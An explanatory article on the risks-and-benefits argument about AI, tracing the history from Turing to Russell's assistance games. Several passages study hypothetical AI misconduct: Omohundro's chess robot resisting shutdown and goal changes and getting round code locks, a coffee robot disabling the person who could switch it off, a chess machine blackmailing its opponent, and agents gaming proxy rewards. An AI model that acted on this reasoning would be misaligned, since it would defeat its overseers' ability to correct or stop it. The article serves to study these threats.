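# The risks and benefits of AI: wrong objectives, growing capability and how to weigh the stakes

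## What the risks-and-benefits argument says

The risks-and-benefits argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that more capable machines could do people a great deal of good, but that a machine working toward the wrong objective does harm, and does more harm as it becomes more capable. The best-known statement is in the first chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (2020). They write that a system deployed with an incorrect objective will have negative consequences, and "the more intelligent the system, the more negative the consequences." They conclude that researchers should instead build machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

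The third edition of the book, from 2009, mentioned existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig moved the subject to the front of the book and argued the case themselves.

### The terms

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts people, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats as agents, so calling something an agent doesn't imply that it is aware. A machine's objective is whatever its makers built or trained it to achieve, such as a room at 20 degrees for a thermostat or checkmate for a chess program.

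Many objectives have to rank a range of outcomes. Researchers do this with utility, a number that stands for how much someone wants an outcome. A passenger might give 10 to arriving on time, 8 to arriving late and 0 to never leaving home. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, a machine compares actions by their expected value, multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A route with a 90 percent chance of arriving on time and a 10 percent chance of arriving late has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8.

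Russell and Norvig use the name "standard model" for the practice of giving a machine a fixed, fully specified objective to optimize. In a route planner, for example, the programmer supplies a destination and a travel time for each stretch of road, and the program finds the fastest route. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has the same structure. The designer supplies a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the system learns to act in the way that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The practice extends well beyond AI. Russell points out that control engineers minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize losses and economists maximize welfare, each with a formula that a person wrote down beforehand.

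Capability is how well a system can achieve whatever objective it pursues, across tasks and settings. This is close to what Russell and Norvig mean by "intelligent", and it leaves open whether the objective is a good one. A stronger chess program, for example, is only better at winning. There is also no single scale of capability. In Russell's example, a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember.

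Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they use a measurable proxy instead. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the first edition of the same book, Russell and Norvig (1995) described a cleaning agent scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the cleanness of a floor is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

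### The car and the chess machine

The objective comes with the task in chess or in finding the shortest path between two points, but not in driving. Telling a self-driving car to reach its destination safely is not enough, because every road carries some risk from other drivers and from failing equipment. Russell and Norvig observe that a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking up its passenger.

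An example with invented numbers shows how much such decisions matter. Suppose driving fast gets the passenger there on time (utility 10) with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, driving slowly gets the passenger there late (utility 8) with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, and staying in the garage has a utility of 0. The designer must still choose a utility for the crash.

| Utility the designer gives to a crash | Expected value of driving fast | Expected value of driving slowly | Staying in the garage | What the car does |
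|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0 | drives fast |
| −10,000 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0 | drives slowly |
| −100,000 | −90.0 | −2.0 | 0 | stays put |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the car does exactly what its objective requires. Only the designer's guess about one number differs between the rows. Russell and Norvig use the term "value alignment problem" for the task of getting such choices right, so that the objective people put into a machine agrees with what they really want.

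Russell and Norvig's second example is a chess machine with an objective that looks complete: to win. This objective is harmless in an ordinary chess program because the program can only choose legal moves. A machine with the same objective that could reason and act beyond the board might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig argue that none of this would be insane or unintelligent, since it follows from making victory the sole objective.

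### The argument in steps

Russell and Norvig do not number their steps. In order, the reasoning runs:

1. Intelligence produces benefits, and greater machine intelligence could produce much larger ones.
2. People cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly for a machine that acts in the real world.
3. A capable optimizer, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores best on its objective, exploits what the specification left out.
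4. After deployment, the makers cannot simply reset the machine, correct the objective and try again.
5. Therefore fixed objectives are unsafe in capable machines.

The argument includes a premise about benefits because without it the easiest response to danger would be to build nothing. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) base this premise on the observation that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence." They write that if machines can magnify that intelligence, an end to disease and poverty is not unfathomable.

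According to the argument, people cannot completely specify their objectives in open-ended settings. Doing so is hard even in small ones. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, one reader's notes on a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, works through the book's example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Suppose the cleaner earns a point for each clean square at each moment. It then gains nothing by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again, but it can shuttle endlessly between two clean squares without lowering its score. If the designer adds a penalty for needless movement, the best behavior changes again, and the cleaner may do better to stop and check the squares from time to time. In a real task, the designer has far more to specify and may have to account for several people's preferences. Russell notes that when a system recommends a medical treatment, the patient, the family, the doctors,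 the insurer, the hospital and the taxpayer all have preferences, and at the start nobody has told the machine what they are.

An optimizer can sacrifice things people care about when its objective omits them. Suppose people care about ten features of an outcome and the objective mentions six. The other four don't affect the score, so the optimizer will push any of them to an extreme if doing so improves the six even slightly. A car that must minimize travel time without colliding with anything, and whose objective omits the passenger's comfort, scores best by braking as late and as hard as its tires allow. A weak optimizer may never find that setting, but a strong one will, so greater capability can make the same omission more harmful. This harm doesn't require malice. Russell writes that there is no need to suppose that a machine becomes conscious and generates its own objectives, because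 the objectives that cause the trouble are the ones people inserted.

Designers can repair a wrong objective if they can start over. For most of AI's history they could, because the systems ran in laboratories and simulators. Russell and Norvig argue that this stops being an option as increasingly capable systems operate in the real world. One reason is that some effects are permanent. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Russell traces the danger to the unpredictability and "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Another reason is that the system might interfere with the repair. A system with a fixed objective scores worse on it if someone changes the objective partway through, so a sufficiently capable system has an incentive to prevent such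 changes in advance.

Russell states the conclusion in two versions. In the more careful one, he says there is very little chance of specifying objectives so well that more capable machines pursuing them are guaranteed to produce good outcomes for people. "Unsafe" then means "without a guarantee", so many such machines might still do no damage. Elsewhere in the same essay, he makes a much stronger claim, that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". A critic could accept the first version and reject the second. Neither applies to tasks such as chess on a simulated board, where people can write down everything that matters within the machine's scope of action. Russell treats those tasks as a special case in which the standard model remains sound.

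### Why redesign and not a halt

Someone who accepts all five steps might well want the work to stop. Russell and Norvig discuss this possibility using what they call the gorilla problem. About seven million years ago, a line of primates split into one branch that led to gorillas and another that led to humans. Gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. If success in AI would put people in the same position, a fear Alan Turing voiced in 1951, then perhaps researchers should stop working on AI and give up its benefits.

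Russell and Norvig answer that people design AI systems, so if the machines ended up in control, that "would be the result of a design failure", and engineers can look for the source of a design failure and remove it. By contrast, if superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, it would be wise to be cautious about opening it. They identify the fixed objective as the source of the failure and propose a machine whose task is to achieve human objectives and which treats its own picture of those objectives as incomplete. Such a machine would have an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn about people's preferences by observation and defer to human control. There were already some early results they could cite, including a proof about when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off.

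The step from "design failure" to "redesign" assumes that a design without a fixed objective can be made to work and that the people who build powerful systems will adopt it. Neither assumption is among the numbered premises. Russell writes that even if researchers overcame every technical obstacle, the problem of ensuring that only suitably designed systems are deployed would remain.

Russell's later statements put more weight on that problem. In October 2025 a group of scientists, religious leaders and other public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. Russell supported the call, describing it in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Four months later, *Big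 Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported Russell's warning that the race between companies could risk human extinction. Russell still argues that builders should change the design, but now adds that they should have to show adequate safety before they go ahead.

### Three quantities inside "more negative"

The claim that harm grows with capability can mean that a more capable system acts on a wrong objective more often, that the result is worse when it does, or that the system reaches more people. For everyday harms that add up case by case, the total is roughly the frequency times the severity times the number of people reached.

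Suppose two AI systems each do one task per user. The weaker one serves 10,000 people and acts on a wrong objective in 1 task out of 100, costing the user $10 each time, for a total of $1,000. The stronger one goes wrong in only 1 task out of 1,000, but each error costs the user $50, and because the system is more useful it serves 10 million people, so the total is $500,000. An individual user is better off with the stronger system, because the expected harm per task is 5 cents instead of 10, but the total harm is 500 times as great. The stronger system can therefore be correctly described as safer, if the measure is harm per task, or as more dangerous, if the measure is total harm.

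Greater capability need not move all three quantities in the same direction. A more capable system might work out what a person meant by a vague instruction, and act on wrong objectives less often. It might also find loopholes that a weaker system would miss. Read strictly, the sentence in *Artificial Intelligence* concerns only how bad each case is, because it starts with a system whose objective is already incorrect and describes what happens as that system becomes more intelligent. Russell has also made this claim without an upper limit, using the phrase "arbitrarily bad consequences" on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*. If the consequences can be that bad, multiplying the three quantities is no longer useful, because one system acting once could affect everybody.

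### Wrong objectives and misuse

Russell and Norvig list other dangers in their section on risks and benefits: autonomous weapons, surveillance and persuasion, biased decisions, effects on employment, safety-critical uses and cybersecurity. They introduce these as risks from misuse, "inadvertent or otherwise". BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces this list for investors.

The five steps above cover only unintended harm from machines whose objectives differ from what people want. Deliberate misuse requires no such difference. If a thief directs a system to break into a bank's computers and it does so, the system's objective matches what its user wants. Greater capability makes this harm worse too, though in a different way, and making the system serve its user's wishes more faithfully would not protect against it.

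Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or a wrong objective. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world, removes the safety catch and deploys a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. The decision to deploy is malicious, but the destruction comes from a wrong objective. The classification of a news feed that maximizes clicks depends on whose wishes count, since the company may be getting what it wants while its readers are not. Russell also describes a future in which people grow feeble because machines manage everything for them. He counts this as misuse, although no one intends harm and it happens because exertion is tiring and people build machines that are slightly too helpful.

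## 1951 to 2022: from early warnings to a proposal to redesign AI

People feared that machines might take control before anyone explained why they would. In a 1951 Manchester lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", in the words Russell quotes. Turing concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a BBC talk that May, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, but added that people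 would still feel greatly humbled.

Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called these predictions "comic-strip stuff", while other scholars read them as satire with a serious point. Turing offered only one premise of the later argument, that greater intelligence brings greater power. He did not discuss what the machines would be trying to achieve, so he did not explain why they would use their power against people.

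### The checkers program and the bottle factory

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), suggested a reason nine years later. He began with checkers, which Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program to learn. A simple checkers program scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. He thought this disproved the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in.

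Wiener's worry applied even to machines without a will. People steer a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, and this fails if the machine acts faster than they can understand it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the brain gets no signals about where the limbs are. His most ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

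Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His warning applied to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, since a wrong purpose does little harm if the owner can stop the machine in time.

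Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. Its central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, reads, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". The exchange reached the newspapers, where reporters had been presenting Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.

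Samuel was right that a machine has no will, but the bottle factory has none either, and it causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner specified. Samuel also conceded a good deal with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", since a programmer who approves of the main goal may never have looked at the smaller goals that follow from it.

Neither man changed his mind. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and blamed the intellectual laziness of the people using them. Samuel was still arguing the point two decades later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), where he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. They had done good, but people could stop and reprogram the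 computers of 1981, so their record could not show whether a warning about machines that people cannot stop was right.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, asked what would happen once machines could do research on machines. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the question to a 1959 lecture. Good said there that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, that the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He thus linked the outcome to the machines' objective a year before Wiener's article.

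Six years later, Good (1965) published the famous version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

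The definition guarantees the first improvement, but an explosion also requires that later improvements don't become too hard. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the first five take 31 years. We can't tell from Good's reasoning which pattern would hold. The difference matters because a fast explosion would leave people little time to notice and correct a wrong objective.

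Good wanted the machine built. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also tried to put a monetary value on it, starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the whole sum could be a loss. He suggested a "megakeynes", a million times Keynes's value, or £100 quadrillion.

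Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage usually drop this condition. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In an autobiographical note from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

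### What a delay costs, and what it can buy

Good wanted the machine built soon and kept under control, but these aims can conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out one way to trade them off in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article about advanced technology in general. He asked how much humanity loses by settling the universe later than it could.

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A mature civilization might use the energy of each star to perform 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could power 10²⁵ simulated human minds. He then repeated the calculation for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible.

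| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once in the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Possible lives lost per century of delay | about 10³⁸ | about 10²³ |
| Possible lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | about 10¹⁴ |

The last row is the row above it divided by the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century, then rounded up. Even the smaller figure is a hundred trillion lives a second, which looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

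Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay loses a slice of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it, and the future is very long. Let P be the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars and T the number of years the settlement would last. The expected number of settled years is P × T. If a delay of d years raises the chance of survival by Δ, the expected number becomes (P + Δ) × (T − d). Setting the two equal gives the longest delay worth accepting:

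d = Δ × T ÷ (P + Δ)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so T can be set at one billion years. For one extra percentage point of safety, Δ is 0.01. Since P + Δ cannot exceed 1, the longest delay worth accepting is at least 10 million years. People could realistically cause a delay of only years or decades, so for someone who reasons this way, almost any gain in safety justifies the delay.

The result depends on how much weight future lives get and whose lives are counted. Bostrom addressed it to utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, and gave a life a billion years from now the same weight as a life today. Economists usually discount future benefits instead. If a delay raises the chance of survival from 90 to 91 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent a year reduces the longest acceptable delay from 11 million years to less than three months. Bostrom's main calculation also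 takes the impersonal view, on which people who may never exist have a claim to be born. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, speed regains much of its importance, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom discussed that view briefly in 2003 and built a 2026 paper around it.

### Self-protection without an instinct

"Astronomical Waste" estimated how much would be lost in a catastrophe but did not describe how a machine would cause one. Two works from 2008 did. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk that the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in Memphis in March 2008, worked out what Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" might be. Omohundro deliberately chose a harmless example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

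The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off or destroys it, so those outcomes score very badly by its own measure and it has reason to prevent them. More energy, space and matter would help it play more or better chess, so it has reason to acquire them, even if they belong to someone else. A faster algorithm would improve its play for as long as it runs. It also has reason to keep anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro expected engineers to respond by forbidding such behavior, for example by locking the robot out of its own code. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system would treat such a lock as another problem to solve.

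Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different designs would come to behave in similar ways. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, using fuel and gaining nothing. A system that could examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and a system without them behaves as though it maximizes expected utility. He allowed some exceptions. A chess robot whose goal is to raise a counter of games won, for instance, can change the counter without playing.

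Omohundro recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object to the argument, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) made a calmer objection, arguing that an optimizing algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined, which for a chess program contains chess moves but no off-switches.

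This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and no amount of computing power would lead one to resist being unplugged. Omohundro's conclusion requires a system that can represent itself, its off switch and the people near the switch, and that chooses among actions in the world. His opening claim that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would come to behave this way therefore assumes that powerful systems will have that broad a scope. A household robot, or an agent with broad access to a computer network, comes much closer to that scope than a chess program does.

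The other publication was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had been writing about the safety of advanced AI for several years. Yudkowsky mainly argued against imagining AI as a kind of person. He wrote that human minds share a design produced by evolution, which machine minds need not share, so people should not expect human kindness or malice from AI by default. A machine with no feelings toward people might still use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

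Yudkowsky also distinguished two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its makers think it does. His example was a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the army trained to spot camouflaged tanks but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a philosophical failure, the makers build what they intended, but it turns out not to be good for anyone. Checking the system more carefully would help with technical failures but would not correct a wrong goal.

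### How the argument entered the textbook

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell recalls that the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence* ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which came to no firm conclusion about whether the outcome would be good or bad. By the third edition, he writes, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but most of them were outside the field.

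That edition gave the subject three and a half pages near the end of the book. The forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reproduces much of the passage. Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI. The first was lost jobs and the last was the end of the human race, for which they gave three possible causes. A system might misread its situation, as when a missile-defense system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. It might have the wrong utility function. For example, a machine told to minimize human suffering could best do so by killing everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Or its learning might lead it to behave in ways nobody intended. Russell and Norvig called this third cause the most serious.

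In 2009, then, Russell and Norvig treated the wrong objective as one of three sources of danger, and not the worst. But their summaries of other people's work already contained much of the later argument. They described Omohundro's chess program and a similar example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. In Minsky's example, a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Summarizing Yudkowsky, they also argued against fixing a machine's values permanently. They wrote that a very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery.

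By 2013 Russell was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried the idea out on an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine an alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had produced almost no reaction. In the 2020 fourth edition of their textbook, he and Norvig centered the argument on the fixed objective.

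### From gorillas to King Midas

The gorilla problem conveys the fear of losing control to a more intelligent species, but it gives an engineer nothing to work on.

In *AI: The Story So Far*, the slides for a talk, Russell asked whether gorillas were glad they had created humans. He then narrowed the worry to systems that are "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". He illustrated this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His food and his family turned to gold too. Midas was ruined because he stated his wish badly and a power carried it out exactly as stated, not because anyone was hostile to him.

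*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes a household robot that is asked to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and cooks the cat, because its instructions didn't specify that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Russell told Conn that a well-designed robot would have asked Midas, before obeying, whether he wanted his food, drink and relatives turned to gold too, or would prefer to point at a few objects and say a magic word. A robot could ask this only if it treated the request as evidence of what Midas wanted, not as the final definition of it. Russell's proposal for redesigning AI grew out of that distinction.

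Russell wrote in 2022 that he believed Turing had in mind a future in which machines take control through fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. Turing's lecture does not mention objectives, so that part of the explanation is Russell's addition. The explanation also does not cover all of the gorilla problem. A machine could understand accurately what people want, run everything well, and still leave them unable to overrule it. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much people value control for its own sake.

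### What success would be worth

Russell also estimated the benefits. He chose the goal of sustainably giving everyone on Earth a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, a goal he called more prosaic than immortality or faster-than-light travel. He defined "respectable" as the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. To meet this goal, world output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

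The net present value of the gain is the sum today that is worth as much as the extra future income. That extra income is $750 trillion − $76 trillion = $674 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a payment that continues forever is worth the yearly amount divided by 0.05, so the gain is worth about $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion.

That total is the value if the whole increase arrives at once. Russell's estimate falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology phases in over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty. He did not give a year-by-year path. If income rose in equal yearly steps, the ten-year figure would be close to $11 quadrillion, and if nothing arrived until year ten, it would be $8.3 quadrillion. His figure lies in between, which implies a slow start with much of the gain coming late. The discount rate matters even more, since the immediate gain is worth $22.5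 quadrillion at 3 percent and $6.7 quadrillion at 10 percent.

An earlier tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and required railways, electricity, aircraft, computers and many other inventions. Russell's estimate does not depend on new inventions on that scale. He assumed that general-purpose AI would use existing technology more effectively, because software and robots could do the work of whole organizations of specialists. Everyone could then have the means to design a bridge, improve a crop or teach a child to read.

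Russell qualified this with the words "politics and economics aside", which is a large exception. World output could reach $750 trillion with most of the money in a few hands, without achieving the goal that defined the figure, a respectable life for everyone. Russell acknowledged that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that economic incentives might slow its spread. He also expected land to become relatively more expensive, since AI cannot make more of it, along with human attention and perhaps raw materials.

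The calculation also assumes that the world economy would stay at $76 trillion forever without AI, so it credits AI with growth that would have happened anyway. It estimates the value of success without subtracting anything for the chance of disaster. Russell used it to explain why investment would continue, since the sum is far larger than everything spent on AI research, and the exact figure hardly matters for that purpose.

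### The skeptics, 2014 to 2019

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a wide audience, and prominent AI researchers began to respond. Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in his slides that the world was, in effect, spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe. He also asked when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. The asteroid comparison is imperfect because nobody can calculate when superhuman AI will arrive the way astronomers can calculate an orbit. Still, a distant date is no reason to wait if the remedy might also take decades. Russell himself was not predicting that superhuman AI would arrive soon. As late as 2022 he called the language understanding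 of AI systems "brittle and often parrot-like" and expected the field to turn back toward logic and probability theory, which it did not do.

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

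Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that the survey had asked about dates, not danger. A person can expect superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and still think it dangerous, and Russell himself had given that answer in the survey. This objection succeeds because Etzioni's numbers describe beliefs about timing, which cannot support his conclusion. Dafoe and Russell's historical example is weaker. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also dismissed ideas that did come to nothing.

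Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people who fear a machine takeover are confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, evolution gave that urge to some social animals, notably human males, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Pinker added that a system clever enough to run the world would hardly misunderstand a simple request.

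The first part is probably right, and Yudkowsky had said something similar about human malice. But it does not answer Omohundro's argument, in which the robot protects itself so that it can keep playing chess. Russell made the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". Pinker's addition confuses understanding a wish with acting on it. A machine might know that its maker meant something else and still pursue the objective it has, much as a tax lawyer can understand what lawmakers intended and use the loophole anyway. Pinker could reasonably reply that designers could use a machine's understanding to set its objective, but whether they could do so reliably was an open engineering question.

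In the autumn of 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*, and Russell responded in the comments on LeCun's Facebook page. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell wrote that if there is any chance of being switched off, the best solution always includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

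Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coffee is worth 1 and the robot has a 1 percent chance of being switched off. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so a perfect optimizer presses the button.

LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic. He answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said designers could add terms to the objective whenever bad behavior appeared. If those measures failed, he argued, a second machine specialized in stopping the first would win, because specialists beat generalists.

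The toy problem can include one of LeCun's safeguards. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.05 from the reward for pressing the button. Pressing it then yields 0.95 and leaving the person alone yields 0.99, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if the chance of a switch-off rises to 10 percent, leaving the person alone yields only 0.90, so the robot presses the button. A much larger penalty would prevent that, but it would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door unless the designer had thought to penalize that too.

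LeCun's point about delivered coffee applies to a single errand but not to a standing order to keep the pot full. His plan to add terms to the objective later works as long as the machine lets people add them, and a machine with a fixed objective can have a reason to prevent that. The claim about specialist machines was a prediction with no evidence for or against it.

By the end, LeCun and Russell agreed that a capable machine given an objective without safeguards might resist being switched off. But LeCun trusted competent engineers to include the necessary safeguards and fix whatever they missed, as they do with other machines. Russell thought no list of safeguards would ever be complete, and wanted a robot that would accept being switched off even if its designers had forgotten something.

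## From 2016: machines that are uncertain about what people want

By the time he argued with LeCun about coffee robots, Russell and several colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had already worked out a design that gives a robot a reason to let people switch it off. The design rests on three principles, which Russell set out in *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
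2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

"Preferences" covers everything a person cares about in how the future turns out. Russell defines "behavior" just as broadly, to include choices, commands, permissions and failures to act, along with the objects and institutions people have made. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he also specified that the machine has no purpose of its own and "no innate desire to protect itself".

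In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, Russell argued that a robot this unsure of its task can still be useful. His example was the instruction to fetch some coffee, which is evidence that coffee is worth more to the person than the robot would otherwise have guessed. The instruction gives no evidence about the value of the vase on the table, but the robot doesn't need to know that value if it leaves the vase where it is. Leaving things alone is usually a good policy, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly to suit themselves.

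### The assistance game

A robot could apply the principles by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998, a program infers from someone's behavior what reward the person seems to be pursuing. A household robot that watched its owner have coffee every morning would infer that coffee is valuable.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two problems with this. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a poor lesson, since the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the heat. Their alternative, which researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

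- a set of possible states of the world, s;
- a set of actions for the human, aᴴ, and another for the robot, aᴿ;
- the probability that each pair of actions leads from one state to another;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants;
- a prior, meaning the probabilities that the players give to each starting state and each value of θ before the game begins;
- a discount factor γ, as in reinforcement learning.

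Only the human knows θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is programmed to do so. Unlike the robot, a human employee has separate interests and needs incentives to serve the employer's.

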